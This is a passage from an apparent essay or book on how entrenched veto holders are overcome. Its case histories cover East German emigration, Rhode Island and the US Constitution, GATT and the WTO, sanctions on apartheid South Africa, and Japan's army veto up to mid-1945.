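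Pfaff went further in his later book, *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006). He compared East Germany with Czechoslovakia, China, Poland and Hungary, and suggested that people will rise against a tightly centralised state with heavy surveillance only after a trigger from outside its political system. The exodus was that trigger, because it gave protesters something to rally around that the secret police could not hide. If Pfaff is right, voice is least able to work alone under the regimes that are hardest to change.

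### The richer Germany next door

The main objection to drawing a general lesson from this case is that few states have been as exposed to exit as East Germany. West Germany spoke the same language and was larger, richer and more democratic. It treated East Germans as its own citizens, so they did not need visas or permission to work. Thompson (1996), in *Why and How East Germans Rebelled*, argues that the GDR could survive only by keeping its people from leaving for West Germany. Polish and Hungarian communists could give up their monopoly on power and hope for a career in the democracy that followed. The SED stood to lose its country as well, so it resisted reform for longer.

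Thompson therefore thinks Hirschman underestimated the leaders' dilemma. Hirschman had described the end of East Germany as a penalty for suppressing exit and voice for so long, which implies that the state might have survived under a more tolerant government. In Thompson's view, a liberal East Germany was never possible. Events after the Wall opened support him. People kept leaving, at about 2,000 a day in January 1990, although they could now protest and vote freely at home. The new government moved elections from May to March to head off a collapse. A conservative alliance that promised quick unification won 48% of the vote, and by October East Germany no longer existed. The list that included many of the dissidents who had wanted to stay and improve the country won about 3%.

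Poland and Hungary both ended one-party rule in 1989 without a mass flight of their citizens, which also limits how much exit can explain. Czechoslovakia followed within weeks of the Wall's fall. Soviet restraint was common to all three countries and East Germany, so it is a better candidate for the underlying cause. East Germany's economy was also failing. The historian Charles Maier stresses economic crisis and corruption at the top, according to civilresistance.info's *German Democratic Republic*, an annotated reading list. At the end of October 1989 the chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, warned the leadership that just stopping the growth of foreign debt would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30%.

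Emigration probably determined when the SED fell and how completely. Without it, the party might have lasted some months longer, or conceded in stages through negotiations, as the Polish party did. But emigration seems unlikely to have brought down the party if Soviet troops had been ready to act.

### Thirteen vetoes in America

In the American case, members left the veto holder behind. The Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, joined thirteen states in a loose union. Its Congress could not levy taxes and had to ask the states for money, which they often did not pay. Any amendment needed the approval of Congress and every state legislature, so each state had a veto.

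Congress tried twice to raise its own revenue through a tax on imports, known as the impost. In 1782 Rhode Island alone rejected the first version. Its lower house voted unanimously against the tax, and Virginia then withdrew its consent. Congress proposed a milder version in 1783. *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution* (Kaminski, Schoenleber and colleagues, 2013) records that Rhode Island accepted this one in 1786. New York would agree only if it kept control of the tax collectors. Congress refused the condition, and New York's legislature rejected the tax in February 1787. New York City was a major port, and the state profited from its own import duties, which people in neighbouring states partly paid through higher prices.

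The delegates who met in Philadelphia that May had instructions to propose amendments to the Articles, which all thirteen states would have had to approve. They instead wrote a new constitution, and its Article VII provided that it would take effect only among the ratifying states, once nine state conventions had approved it. James Madison defended this breach in *The Federalist* No. 40 by pointing to Rhode Island and arguing that it was absurd to let one-sixtieth of the people decide the fate of the rest.

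The requirement that nine states ratify the Constitution before it took effect made leaving the old union safe. A state that left by itself would have been weak and isolated, but ratifying committed a state to nothing until eight others had done the same. Each new ratification made it more likely that the states still undecided would soon find the old union empty.

New York felt this pressure. When its convention met in June 1788, opponents of the Constitution outnumbered supporters 46 to 19. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify on 21 June, and Virginia followed a few days later. New York could no longer stop the new government, only choose whether to join it. There was also talk that New York City would break away and join by itself. On 26 July the convention ratified, 30 votes to 27. The state that had vetoed a modest import tax eighteen months earlier now accepted a federal government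 with a general power to tax.

### Rhode Island holds out

Rhode Island had refused three times to send delegates to Philadelphia. The Country party, which drew its support from the farming towns, controlled the state. In 1786 it had issued large amounts of paper money, and it was using the depreciated notes to pay off the state's war debt. According to the local history site Small State Big History, the legislature had made it a crime to refuse the notes as payment. The new Constitution would forbid states to issue paper money.

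Instead of allowing the convention that the Constitution's framers had asked for, the party put ratification to a popular vote in town meetings in March 1788. The Constitution lost by 2,714 to 238. Many supporters in Providence and Newport boycotted the vote, so the margin overstates the opposition, but only two of thirty towns voted in favour. The lower house then repeatedly rejected motions for a convention, for instance by 40 to 14 in November 1788 and by 39 to 17 in October 1789. By then the new federal government had been at work for months. North Carolina, the only other state still outside it, ratified that November.

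Staying outside the Union was expensive for Rhode Island's merchants, which helped push the state toward ratification. Federal law treated the state's ships as foreign, which meant higher duties in American ports. Providence and Newport petitioned Congress for an exemption in August 1789, and the legislature made the same request in September. In January 1790 the legislature finally agreed to call a ratifying convention, after Governor John Collins broke a tie in the upper house. It sent the news to Congress with a request for more relief on trade.

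Public opinion had moved much less. The Country party dropped Collins because of his vote, and its new candidate, Arthur Fenner, became governor in April without opposition. The convention met in March and voted 41 to 28 to postpone a decision.

### The Senate's bill and the last votes

On 18 May 1790 the Senate passed a bill, by 13 votes to 8, that would have banned all imports from Rhode Island and barred American ships from its ports. It would also have required the state to pay $25,000 by December as its share of old national expenses. Senator Pierce Butler of South Carolina recorded in his notes the complaint that so small a part of the country could veto the interests of the whole.

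The bill's opponents thought it was extortion. Senator William Maclay of Pennsylvania wrote in his journal, which Kaminski and colleagues reprint, that its supporters meant to use it as a highwayman uses a pistol. He also suspected that New York's politicians wanted two more northern senators to help them keep the national capital. Supporters did not entirely deny that the bill was bullying. Ralph Izard of South Carolina said he would gladly accept a less tyrannical method if anyone could think of one.

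The House of Representatives never voted on the bill. A French diplomat reported that the House was delaying so that Rhode Island's convention could act first. The bill's text reached Providence on 20 May, and on the same day Governor Fenner wrote to President Washington that the state would soon ratify. The convention met again the following week and approved the Constitution on 29 May by 34 votes to 32.

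The timing suggests that the threat worked, and a letter written beforehand supports this. On 11 May William Ellery, a federal official in Newport, predicted that the convention would adjourn again unless Congress made the opponents feel that holding out would hurt them. His letter is better evidence than a later explanation would be because he wrote it before the event, although he wanted Congress to act and was hoping for a better federal job.

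The state had also finished paying off its debt with paper money in September 1789, so the Country party had already got most of what it wanted from staying out. Congress had met some of the opponents' objections by proposing amendments that later became the Bill of Rights. Ellery had heard that Fenner might change his mind if a friend could keep his post as a customs collector.

The other states had gone ahead with the new Union without Rhode Island, and the state was now in danger of losing its own richest towns, which were on the coast. Murray Rothbard writes in *Conceived in Liberty* that Providence had announced its secession from Rhode Island until the state ratified the Constitution, and that Newport and other towns threatened to follow. Supporters of the Constitution had already asked a member of Congress whether Congress would protect them if they seceded.

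Because the margin was only two votes, any of these pressures could have been decisive, and the records do not show which one was. The state's voters had just re-elected the Constitution's opponents, yet the state accepted it within weeks. The consequences of refusing seem to have worsened faster than support for the Constitution grew.

### From GATT to the World Trade Organization

Something similar happened in world trade two centuries later. Under the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), amendments bound only the countries that accepted them. The agreement's central rule entitled every member to the lowest tariff that another member offered to anyone, and changing that rule required unanimous consent. A country could therefore refuse new obligations, such as rules on patents, and still benefit from everyone else's tariff cuts.

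During the Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986–94), diplomats from some poorer countries said privately that they planned to do this. The United States and the European Community wanted to stop them. Raghavan (1990), in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform*, reported on plans to combine the results into a single package that each country would have to accept or reject as a whole. According to a European paper, the two powers might later use the idea of leaving GATT and founding a new one "as a leverage".

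The talks produced a new treaty, which set up the World Trade Organization (WTO) in January 1995. A country that refused to join would have kept its rights under an agreement that its biggest customers were about to abandon. The United States wanted to leave the old GATT almost at once, and was the only country to take that position, according to *US to Give Notice to Quit GATT 1947* (Raghavan, 1994). *One Year Cohabitation of WTO, GATT 1947* (Raghavan, 1994) reports that a month later it appeared willing to let the two agreements overlap for a year. The old GATT ended at the close of 1995, and nearly all of its 128 members joined the WTO within a few years.

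Here the strongest members left to impose terms on weaker ones. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) argues that trade rounds formally ended by consensus but that powerful countries decided their content, and that the results were lopsided and may have left some countries worse off. Members can get around a veto by leaving the veto holder behind, whether the reform they want is good or bad.

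It also did not get rid of vetoes for long. The WTO kept the rule of deciding by consensus, and Goldstein and Sykes list that rule among the reasons the organisation lost American support over the next two decades. They describe what followed under President Trump as an informal American exit. Howse (2026) discusses whether the other members should expel the United States.

### Leaving a ruler and leaving a holdout behind

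Citizens who leave a country one by one each give up a home and often a family, while the ruler keeps the land, the army and the power to close the border. Members of a union who leave together take their territory and taxes with them and give up very little. The holdout keeps its veto, but over an organisation that no longer does anything. In 1789, for example, Rhode Island could still have refused to amend the Articles of Confederation, but its refusal would have had no effect.

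Both kinds of exit required an alternative to join. West Germany gave East Germans citizenship on arrival. The American states had a complete constitution, and the trading nations had a finished treaty. Complaints about Rhode Island's veto in 1782 achieved nothing because there was not yet another union to join.

The departures also had to hurt those left behind. About 2% of East Germans moved west in 1989, many of them young and skilled, and hospitals were soon short of doctors and nurses. The departures hurt the SED even more because millions of others could see them and might follow. In America, most of the country left. Rhode Island had less than 2% of the people, and as a small trading state it could not do without the other 98%. A larger or more self-sufficient state might have held out for years.

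Finally, those leaving had to be allowed to go. Hungary opened its border, and Soviet troops did not intervene to help the SED close East Germany's. The old American Congress had no means of holding the states to the Articles, and most of its members wanted to leave anyway. The eleven southern states that left the Union in 1860 and 1861 also had a new constitution to join, and their absence hurt the Union. But the remaining states fought a four-year war and brought them back.

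The Security Council's five permanent members would be much harder to leave behind than Rhode Island. The other members of the United Nations could in principle found a new organisation in which nobody had a veto, but without the United States, China and Russia, and most of the world's nuclear weapons, it could do little about the most dangerous conflicts. Leaving to found a new organisation worked in trade because the powers that everyone needed were the ones that left.

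## Case history of foreign pressure: South Africa and the end of apartheid

Apartheid, the system of racial rule that the National Party built after taking office in 1948, ended through negotiations between 1990 and 1994. No foreign army had invaded, and the government still controlled the country when the talks began. South Africa's white minority had lived with foreign embargoes for more than a quarter of a century before it agreed to give up its monopoly on power, whereas Rhode Island ratified the Constitution eleven days after the Senate voted to cut off its trade. People still disagree about how much the embargoes contributed to the white minority's decision.

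### A chamber that could not lose

The South African Government's *Republic of South Africa Constitution Act 110 of 1983* looked like a concession. Parliament had been all white, and the Act gave a House each to Indians and to coloured people (the official term for people of mixed ancestry). Africans, about three-quarters of the population, still had no vote. The Act also protected the white House of Assembly in several ways:

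- An electoral college of 88 chose the State President by majority vote. The House of Assembly supplied 50 of the 88, and the party that controlled the House could pick all 50.
- When the Houses disagreed about a bill, the president could send it to a President's Council of 60 for a final decision. The House of Assembly named 20 of its members and the president named 25, of whom 10 had to be nominees of opposition parties. The National Party could therefore count on 35 votes.
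- If so many members of a House resigned or stayed away that it could not function, Parliament carried on without it, so a boycott could not stop legislation.
- Any change to the right to vote needed a majority of all the members of every House.

Under the last of these rules, the coloured and Indian Houses could also block a wider franchise, but neither could bring one about. The National Party could veto any change, and it depended on white voters, who could replace it with a party more hostile to reform. In November 1983 these voters approved the new constitution with 66% of the vote, on a turnout of 76%, according to South African History Online's *A White Referendum*. Only about 30% of registered coloured voters and 20% of registered Indian voters took part in the 1984 elections, according to Country Studies' *Limited Reforms*, part of a US Library of Congress series.

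### Arms and oil

The United Nations Security Council called for an arms embargo in 1963 and made it compulsory in 1977, but never went further. *Squeezing Apartheid* (Davis, 1993) recounts how the United States, Britain and France used their own entrenched vetoes to block every proposal for compulsory economic sanctions. Davis had campaigned for sanctions since 1966.

Western states weakened the arms embargo by helping South Africa build its own arms industry and selling it "civilian" equipment that its forces could use. The UN committee that monitored the embargo also had a weak mandate. Sidiropoulos (2008), in *Southern Africa's Sanctions Experience*, concludes that the embargo had limited impact, though she adds that by the mid- to late 1980s the government could no longer sustain its defence budget. Davis stresses that South Africa paid up to double for weapons on the black market and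 that its aircraft became outdated.

Oil followed a similar pattern. Arab exporters stopped supplying South Africa in 1973, but multinational oil companies kept supplying it. The embargo made oil much more expensive but never cut off the supply. President P.W. Botha admitted in 1986 that the country had paid as much as 22 billion rand in premiums between 1973 and 1984.

### The banks stop lending

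Private banks dealt the most damaging blow. In the early 1980s foreigners became wary of owning factories and mines in South Africa and made short-term loans instead. By 1985 loans made up over 60% of the country's foreign liabilities, and 70% of these loans fell due within a year, according to Coulibaly in *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*. South Africa therefore depended on its lenders' willingness to renew them.

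At the end of July 1985 Chase Manhattan, a large New York bank, decided not to renew its short-term loans to South African borrowers. The rand lost 11.5% of its value within a few hours of the news, as The Press reported in *Bank opts out, rand falls* (1985). Other banks followed Chase, and on 1 September the government suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt. The banks had called in $14 billion of short-term loans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Africa Again Freezes Debt Payment* (1985).

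No government had told Chase to stop lending. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa, Banks Agree on Interim Plan to End Debt Payment Freeze* attributes the banks' refusal to the growth of anti-apartheid activism in their own countries and the violence in South Africa. Bankers also doubted that the white government was stable. Unrest in South Africa therefore helped cause the foreign pressure.

The freeze hurt the banks too, and they soon accepted an interim plan in 1986, although Desmond Tutu, then an Anglican bishop, and two other church leaders had asked them not to deal with the government at all. A longer agreement in March 1987 kept $13 billion frozen until June 1990 while South Africa went on paying interest, according to Multinational Monitor (1988). The country had escaped default, but it could borrow almost nothing new. Evans (1991), in *The great trek back to market*, describes its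 companies and banks as almost totally excluded from international capital markets from 1986 to 1989.

To pay its creditors, South Africa now had to sell more abroad than it bought. It ran a current account surplus of 6% of GDP in 1985, and the South African Reserve Bank's *Quarterly economic review* explains that this surplus financed the outflow of capital. The country could not spend that money on imported machinery.

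### The American sanctions law

In October 1986 the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The Act banned new investment and new bank loans, sales to the South African police and military, direct flights, and imports of coal, iron, steel, uranium and farm products. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, points out that despite its name the Act left out strategic minerals, diamonds and gold, which was South Africa's largest export. In many years, according to Davis, gold accounted for 40–50% of the country's foreign exchange earnings.

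The ban on loans also had a gap. American banks could not legally renew their old loans, but the 1987 agreement treated the loans as "in standstill" rather than renewed, and an exception in the Act let the banks convert them into ten-year debt.

In *The Origins and Demise of South African Apartheid* (1998), the economists Anton Lowenberg and William Kaempfer attribute such gaps to politics. A government that wanted to do the most damage would ban goods that neither side could easily replace. One that mainly wants to satisfy campaigners at home without upsetting its own industries will ban goods it can easily buy elsewhere. In his review of the book for the Independent Institute, the economist Walter Williams notes, as an example, that the United States banned South African farm products, while European countries, which bought a lot of them in winter, did not.

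The rock lobster trade shows how producers adapted. The United States had bought about half of South Africa's catch by volume, worth some $30 million a year. Conboy and Timmons report in *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa* (1987) that exporters found other buyers for almost 70% of the lost sales, at lower prices, and that black fishermen bore most of the loss. They were writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the sanctions.

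### Who bought the factories

Foreign companies were leaving at the same time. Between 350 and 400 American firms had direct investments in South Africa at the start of 1984, and by mid-1988 only 136 remained. Some left for commercial reasons, but many had to choose between their South African business and their customers at home. Dozens of American states and cities had sold their shares in companies that operated there or refused to buy from them.

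Foreign companies that disinvest usually have to sell their assets cheaply, because many others are selling at the same time. Lowenberg and Kaempfer therefore argue that disinvestment gave a windfall to South Africans with money, who were overwhelmingly white. According to a summary by AIER, a free-market institute, they even suggest that sanctions might have strengthened the apartheid government. When the British bank Barclays sold its South African subsidiary, the main buyer was the mining group Anglo American. South Africa also made departing investors change their money at a special, much worse exchange rate, so Barclays would be able to take home only about half of the sale price.

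Later research supports the point about buyers. Barnard and Luiz found that multinationals repeatedly lost out to the local economic elite. They sold to this elite when they left, kept helping the buyers so that payments would continue, and sometimes bought the same assets back when sanctions ended. According to the South African Labour Bulletin, at least 57 of the 114 companies that "disinvested" between January 1986 and April 1988 kept a licence, a loan or some other link. The firms that left were often the better employers. *South African Disinvestment*, a 1988 study, found that companies under pressure from institutional shareholders were more likely to run fair employment programmes and to leave.

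Still, the country can lose even when the buyers get a bargain. A businessman who buys a car plant at half price is richer, but the next plant may never open if nobody abroad will pay for it. Lowenberg and Kaempfer's argument is a much stronger objection to selling existing assets as a form of pressure than to refusing new money.

### Angola and Namibia

South Africa had ruled neighbouring Namibia since the First World War and had repeatedly sent troops into Angola since 1975, partly to fight Namibian guerrillas based there. The Angolan government had Soviet weapons and Cuban soldiers. In 1987 and 1988 a South African offensive stalled around the town of Cuito Cuanavale, and Cuba increased its force in Angola to about 50,000. Davis counts the arms embargo among the reasons South Africa could not win.

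According to the United Nations University, South Africa agreed in December 1988 to steps towards Namibian independence, which followed on 21 March 1990. In return, Cuba agreed to withdraw from Angola. South Africa gave up a territory it had held for more than seventy years, but Cuba's withdrawal also removed the largest hostile army in the region.

### The concession

Botha had a stroke in January 1989, and his party pushed him out of the presidency in August. On 2 February 1990 his successor, F.W. de Klerk, legalised more than thirty organisations, including the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, which the government had banned in 1960. He also announced that he would free Nelson Mandela, the ANC's most famous imprisoned member, and negotiate a new constitution.

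White voters could still have stopped de Klerk. After the National Party lost a by-election to the Conservatives, who wanted to keep apartheid, he called a referendum for 17 March 1992, asking whites whether they supported continuing the reforms. His campaign warned them that a no vote would bring back sanctions and isolation. About 69% voted yes, on a turnout of 85%.

The National Party tried to keep part of its veto by seeking a constitution that required permanent power-sharing by consensus, which would have let a minority party keep blocking the majority. The two sides compromised on a five-year coalition government, according to Country Studies' *The Constitution*. In December 1993, with the National Party's consent, the old Parliament adopted the interim constitution that abolished its own privileges, and in April 1994 all adults could vote. The National Party left the coalition early,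 in 1996.

### Levy's case against sanctions

In *Sanctions on South Africa*, the economist Philip Levy (1999) says he thinks sanctions had very little to do with the end of apartheid. He notes that they did limited economic damage and that a long time passed between the main sanctions and the political change. He accepts that sanctions can't be ruled out as a cause, since they came first, but thinks their main effect was probably psychological, in making white South Africans feel like outcasts. He concludes that South Africa should not serve as the one great example of effective sanctions. This matters because defenders of sanctions rely heavily on this case, whatever the average success rate.

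Levy thinks apartheid's end is better explained by the collapse of the communist bloc, on top of the system's own inefficiency and opposition at home. The ANC was closely allied with the South African Communist Party and received Soviet weapons and training, so the National Party saw majority rule as handing the country to the Soviet camp. That danger faded when the governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989. The ANC also lost much of its outside support, which gave it more reason to compromise. Lowenberg and Kaempfer agree, and call the opening of the Berlin Wall, twelve weeks before de Klerk's speech, probably the most immediate cause of the ANC's legalisation.

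They argue that the deeper cause was domestic. In their view, apartheid was a way of redistributing income to white workers and farmers, and it had become too expensive. It kept Africans out of skilled jobs when there were no longer enough whites to fill them, and it required separate government departments for each race. As Afrikaners (the descendants of mainly Dutch settlers, and the National Party's core supporters) gained education and capital, fewer of them needed apartheid's protection.

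Four and a half years passed between Chase's decision and de Klerk's speech, the delay that troubles Levy. The government first responded by becoming harsher. It extended a state of emergency to the whole country in 1986, and by February 1987 it had detained an estimated 30,000 people. In May 1987 white voters made the Conservative Party the official opposition, which Conboy and Timmons attribute partly to anger at foreign interference.

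The Soviet explanation also fits the dates imperfectly. Botha's government set up a committee for talks with Mandela in May 1988, and Botha met him in July 1989, four months before the Berlin Wall opened. The government had therefore begun looking for a settlement while the communist bloc still existed. This does not refute Levy, because Gorbachev was already reducing Soviet commitments in Africa by then. Nothing Botha did in public suggests that he would ever have legalised the ANC.

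### The case for sanctions

The best reply to Levy is that the financial squeeze did far more harm than the trade bans. Coulibaly compared the South African economy from 1985 to 1993 with a projection based on its earlier growth. Investment averaged 25.6% below its projected level, and output per worker averaged 9.5% below its own. When the sanctions ended, growth in output per worker rose from 0.8% a year to 3.7%.

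These figures probably overstate the effect of sanctions on de Klerk's decision. Three of the nine years came after 1990. The gold price had fallen from an average of $613 an ounce in 1980 to around $350, and, as Coulibaly acknowledges, investors might have stayed away from a country in revolt without any sanctions. Estimates of the money lost also vary widely:

| Estimate | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
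| US General Accounting Office: capital that left | January 1985 to June 1989 | $10.8 billion |
| IMF: foreign investment forgone | 1985–91 | $8 billion, or 3% of GDP over the period |
| Bankers' study cited by Davis: total cost of sanctions | 1985–89 | $32–40 billion |

The first two rows come from Coulibaly. An annual loss of about 3% of GDP is uncomfortable but hardly crippling, which fits Levy's view. The bankers' figure is several times larger because it is an estimate of the total cost.

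Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a sanction. If the word covers only what governments banned, the damage was modest and Levy is probably right. If it includes the banks' refusal to lend, the damage was serious. But the banks acted partly out of fear for their money, so some of that damage would have occurred without any campaign. Even when lenders withdraw only because a country looks unstable, they still put outside pressure on a veto holder, who has to deal with it whether or not it counts as a sanction.

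The elite's behaviour after the debt crisis also suggests that financial pressure mattered. In September 1985, about two weeks after the government froze its debts, the chairman of Anglo American led a group of businessmen to Zambia to meet the ANC's exiled leaders. In June 1986 the chairman of the Broederbond, a secret society to which most leading Afrikaners in government belonged, met senior ANC figures in New York. The society also sent its members a paper that favoured negotiation. People who expected white rule to last indefinitely would have had little reason to take these risks.

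Some insiders nevertheless denied that sanctions had changed their minds. In March 1987, 27 professors at Stellenbosch, the university that had supplied much of apartheid's intellectual defence, resigned from the National Party and demanded an end to all discriminatory laws. One of them, Sampie Terreblanche, who had been close to Botha, told Conboy and Timmons that sanctions had been "disastrous" for reform.

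The main participants also disagreed. Mandela and Tutu both credited sanctions, according to AIER, and the ANC did not ask the world to lift them until September 1993, which suggests that it thought they still gave it leverage. In his February 1990 speech, de Klerk pointed to the collapse of communism, and he later argued that sanctions had in some ways delayed reform. Neither side is neutral. The ANC wanted to thank its supporters abroad and keep them active, while a president who has given up power will usually prefer to say that he chose to. Alsheh (2019), in *Sanctions Against South Africa*, argues that Thabo Mbeki, Mandela's successor, later promoted the story of successful sanctions because it suited his foreign policy, and that activists inside the country lost credit as a result.

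The United Nations University's *South Africa and Apartheid (1962–1993)* (2024) gives economic sanctions a "pivotal role". But Davis, after 27 years of campaigning, wrote that she could not call them swift or overwhelmingly effective. She added that their supporters had never expected sanctions to end apartheid by themselves, and had meant them to help a struggle already under way.

### Strikes and township revolt

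That struggle grew quickly after the 1983 constitution, which showed Africans that the government's idea of reform did not include them. The United Democratic Front, a coalition of churches, unions and community groups, claimed three million members by early 1984. A union federation founded in December 1985 represented more than 500,000 workers. Residents of the black townships attacked council buildings and the homes of black policemen and councillors, whom the government needed to run the townships. Deaths in political violence rose from 174 in 1984 to 879 in 1985.

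Africans could not vote, and few could leave, but they did most of the country's work and could stop doing it. A strike withdraws labour without anyone emigrating, so it has some of the force of exit. The white government often detained union leaders, but it could not replace the miners, so it depended on the labour of the people it ruled in a way that a ruler funded by oil does not.

The revolt also set off much of the foreign pressure. Television pictures of police violence fed the American campaign for sanctions, and the unrest frightened the banks. Without the revolt there would probably have been no debt crisis in 1985 and no Anti-Apartheid Act in 1986. This is a strong reason to rank internal resistance above sanctions as a cause, but resistance was not sufficient on its own. The army and police remained loyal, and by 1988 the emergency had contained the worst of the revolt. The government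 could have held on for some more years, with growing losses.

### Causes that arrived together

Between 1985 and 1990 South Africa had a debt crisis, a wave of strikes, an expensive war, new sanctions and a change of president, and its main foreign enemy collapsed. All of these pushed toward ending apartheid, which happened only once. Measuring the effect of sanctions would require a second South Africa with the same unions, president and collapse in eastern Europe, but with its foreign loans intact. More documents would help show what de Klerk and his colleagues thought, but they would not supply that comparison.

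There may be no correct share to give each cause, because the outcome may have needed all of them. In the earlier worked example, a veto holder gets 100 from refusing reform and 60 from accepting it. Suppose that 25 of the 40 points it would lose come from the fear that reform will let in a government backed by a hostile superpower. Strikes, debt and sanctions then lower the value of refusal to 80, but the holder still refuses because reform is worth only 60. When the superpower's bloc collapses, that fear disappears, the value of reform rises to 85, and the holder accepts. Without the strikes, debt and sanctions, it would still have refused, because refusal would have been worth 100.

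The timing in South Africa fits this pattern reasonably well. Several years of economic pressure produced secret talks but no surrender, and the public concession came within months of the upheaval in eastern Europe. De Klerk also moved when his government was under less military threat than at any time in the previous decade, as the Cubans were leaving Angola.

Soviet retreat therefore helped to end two vetoes in opposite ways. It left the East German party without a protector, which made refusing reform more dangerous, whereas the National Party could give way more safely because it had lost an enemy. Most outside pressure is meant to make refusal worse for the veto holder, but the shock that may have mattered most in South Africa made reform less frightening, and it was not planned by the people who had spent decades trying to force the government to change.

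## Case history of war: Japan from army veto to occupation

South Africa's rulers gave up their veto while their army was still undefeated. In Japan, the army itself held a veto over every civilian government and kept it through nearly a decade of growing economic pressure. It lost that veto only after a foreign coalition defeated Japan, occupied it and disbanded the army.

### How the army could bring down a government

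Japan adopted its Prussian-style constitution in 1889, a generation after the American fleet's arrival. Article 11, as translated in the National Diet Library's *The Constitution of the Empire of Japan*, gave the emperor "the supreme command of the Army and Navy", and Article 12 let him decide their size and organisation. Neither article mentioned the cabinet or the Diet (the parliament). The army and navy concluded that they answered only to the emperor, who seldom gave them orders.

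Their veto over governments came from a separate imperial ordinance, which from 1900 required the army and navy ministers to be generals or admirals on active duty. Such officers would not serve against their service's wishes. The army could therefore stop a cabinet from forming by refusing to name a minister, or bring one down by withdrawing its minister and refusing to replace him.

The army used this power to bring down a cabinet in 1912, and the public outcry led the government after next to open the posts to retired officers in 1913. A later cabinet restricted them to serving officers again in 1936, according to Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Junior officers had just attempted a coup, and the army said it wanted to stop generals it had retired for sympathising with them from returning as ministers. The restored rule soon hurt that cabinet. In January 1937 the army minister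 threatened to resign unless the Diet was dissolved, and the cabinet resigned, as The New Zealand Herald's *Japan's New Cabinet* (1937) reported.

The emperor then asked Ugaki Kazushige, a retired general, to form a government. The National Diet Library's *Stillbirth of the UGAKI Cabinet* describes the next five days. Officers in the General Staff objected to his ties with political parties and big business, and suspected him of involvement in an earlier coup plot. The army's three top generals decided to recommend nobody as army minister. Ugaki considered asking the emperor to intervene but could not bring himself to. On 29 January he gave up, writing of his regret that "Your Majesty's Army" had obstructed an imperial order.

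In 1940 the army removed Prime Minister Yonai Mitsumasa, an admiral whom the emperor had personally recommended. Yonai opposed an alliance with Germany, which had just conquered France, and the army badly wanted one. A document from the Tokyo war crimes trial, held by the University of Virginia Law Library, records that on 8 July the vice army minister told the emperor's closest adviser, Kido Koichi, that a change of cabinet was inevitable. On 16 July the army minister resigned, the army refused to name a successor, and Yonai's government fell. The emperor did not reverse the removal, but *The Shōwa Political Crisis, July 1940* argues that historians have overlooked how much it damaged the army's relations with him.

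The army's veto was entrenched in practice. To repeal the ordinance, a cabinet would have needed the emperor's approval and would first have had to survive the loss of its army minister. Changing the constitution was harder, because Article 73 allowed the Diet to consider only amendments that the emperor submitted and required two-thirds majorities in both houses.

The army could not simply dictate policy, however, because the navy had the same veto. The navy minister held up the German alliance until he fell ill in September 1940. Power within the army was also spread among several officers, so persuading or frightening one person was not enough to change its position. In the Yonai crisis, the vice minister and two officers below him chose the next army minister, and their superiors approved the choice afterwards.

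### Oil and the decision for war

The United States began putting pressure on Japan long before the oil embargo. It ended loans to Japan in January 1932, after Japan's army seized Manchuria, and managed trade with Japan from 1933, according to Lehmann (2009). It discouraged aircraft sales in 1938. In July 1940, according to EBSCO, President Roosevelt restricted exports of scrap steel, lubricating oil and aviation fuel. During those years the army extended its war in China and strengthened its hold on the cabinet.

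In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt froze Japan's money in the United States. To buy American oil, Japan now needed both an export licence and the release of frozen funds, as Friar Musings' *The Financial Freeze* (2026) explains. Roosevelt intended to keep some oil flowing, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*. But a committee of officials dominated by Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson never released the money. Britain and the Dutch imposed similar measures.

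Japan had bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, and its navy chief told the emperor that reserves would last two years, or eighteen months in a war. On 6 September the leaders agreed to be ready to fight by late October if diplomacy failed. The Americans wanted Japan to leave China. Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro was prepared to discuss a withdrawal, but his army minister, Tojo Hideki, refused, and the cabinet fell in mid-October. Tojo became prime minister. An imperial conference approved war on 1 December, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Malaya on 7 December (8 December in Tokyo).

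The earlier worked example shows how an embargo can fail in this way. The veto holder gets 100 from refusing a demand and 60 from accepting it. Suppose an embargo lowers the value of refusing by 3 a month, and the holder thinks going to war is worth 75. After nine months refusing is worth 73, so the holder goes to war. Accepting would not beat refusing until the fourteenth month, and at 60 it would still be worse than war. Fighting also uses oil, so a holder who expects to fight does better to start before its supply runs low.

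Historians disagree about how far the embargo caused the war. In *Bankrupting the Enemy*, Edward Miller argues that Roosevelt wanted a temporary squeeze to bring Japan to its senses, but was thwarted by what the U.S. Naval Institute's summary of the book calls "opportunistic bureaucrats". If so, the United States never deliberately chose the policy that cornered Japan. But Roosevelt and Secretary of State Cordell Hull both left the embargo in place, as the blog Giddy Minds (2022) points out. Hull did not want to appear to give way to Japan.

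Japan's own ambitions may also have led it to war. In June 1940, more than a year before the freeze, the army had drawn up plans to take Singapore and the Dutch East Indies, though armies make many plans they never use. The embargo probably explains why Japan attacked when it did. It is less clear that Japan would have stayed at peace without it, since the army was looking for resources that would end its dependence on American goodwill.

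Ignorance is not a sufficient explanation either. *Planning for War (2020)* describes elite staff officers who had learned to carefully compare Japan's resources with those of its likely enemies. Many knew Japan's odds in a long war, but they would not accept the demand to leave China.

### Six leaders and two failing plans

Tojo resigned in July 1944, after American forces took the island of Saipan and senior statesmen turned against him. His successors still needed the army's consent, because defeat had not yet removed its veto.

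By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered and American bombers were burning Japan's cities. The six men of the Supreme War Council decided questions of war and peace, and could act only unanimously. Prime Minister Suzuki Kantaro, Foreign Minister Togo Shigenori and Navy Minister Yonai, the prime minister the army had overthrown in 1940, were looking for a way to end the war. Army Minister Anami Korechika, who as vice minister had helped to overthrow Yonai, wanted better terms. So did the army's chief of staff, Umezu Yoshijiro, and the navy's, Toyoda Soemu.

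The government hoped that the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, would mediate a peace that left Japan unoccupied. The generals also planned to inflict such losses on an American landing in Kyushu, the southernmost main island, that the United States would offer terms. In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, the Allies demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces, but the government waited for a Soviet reply.

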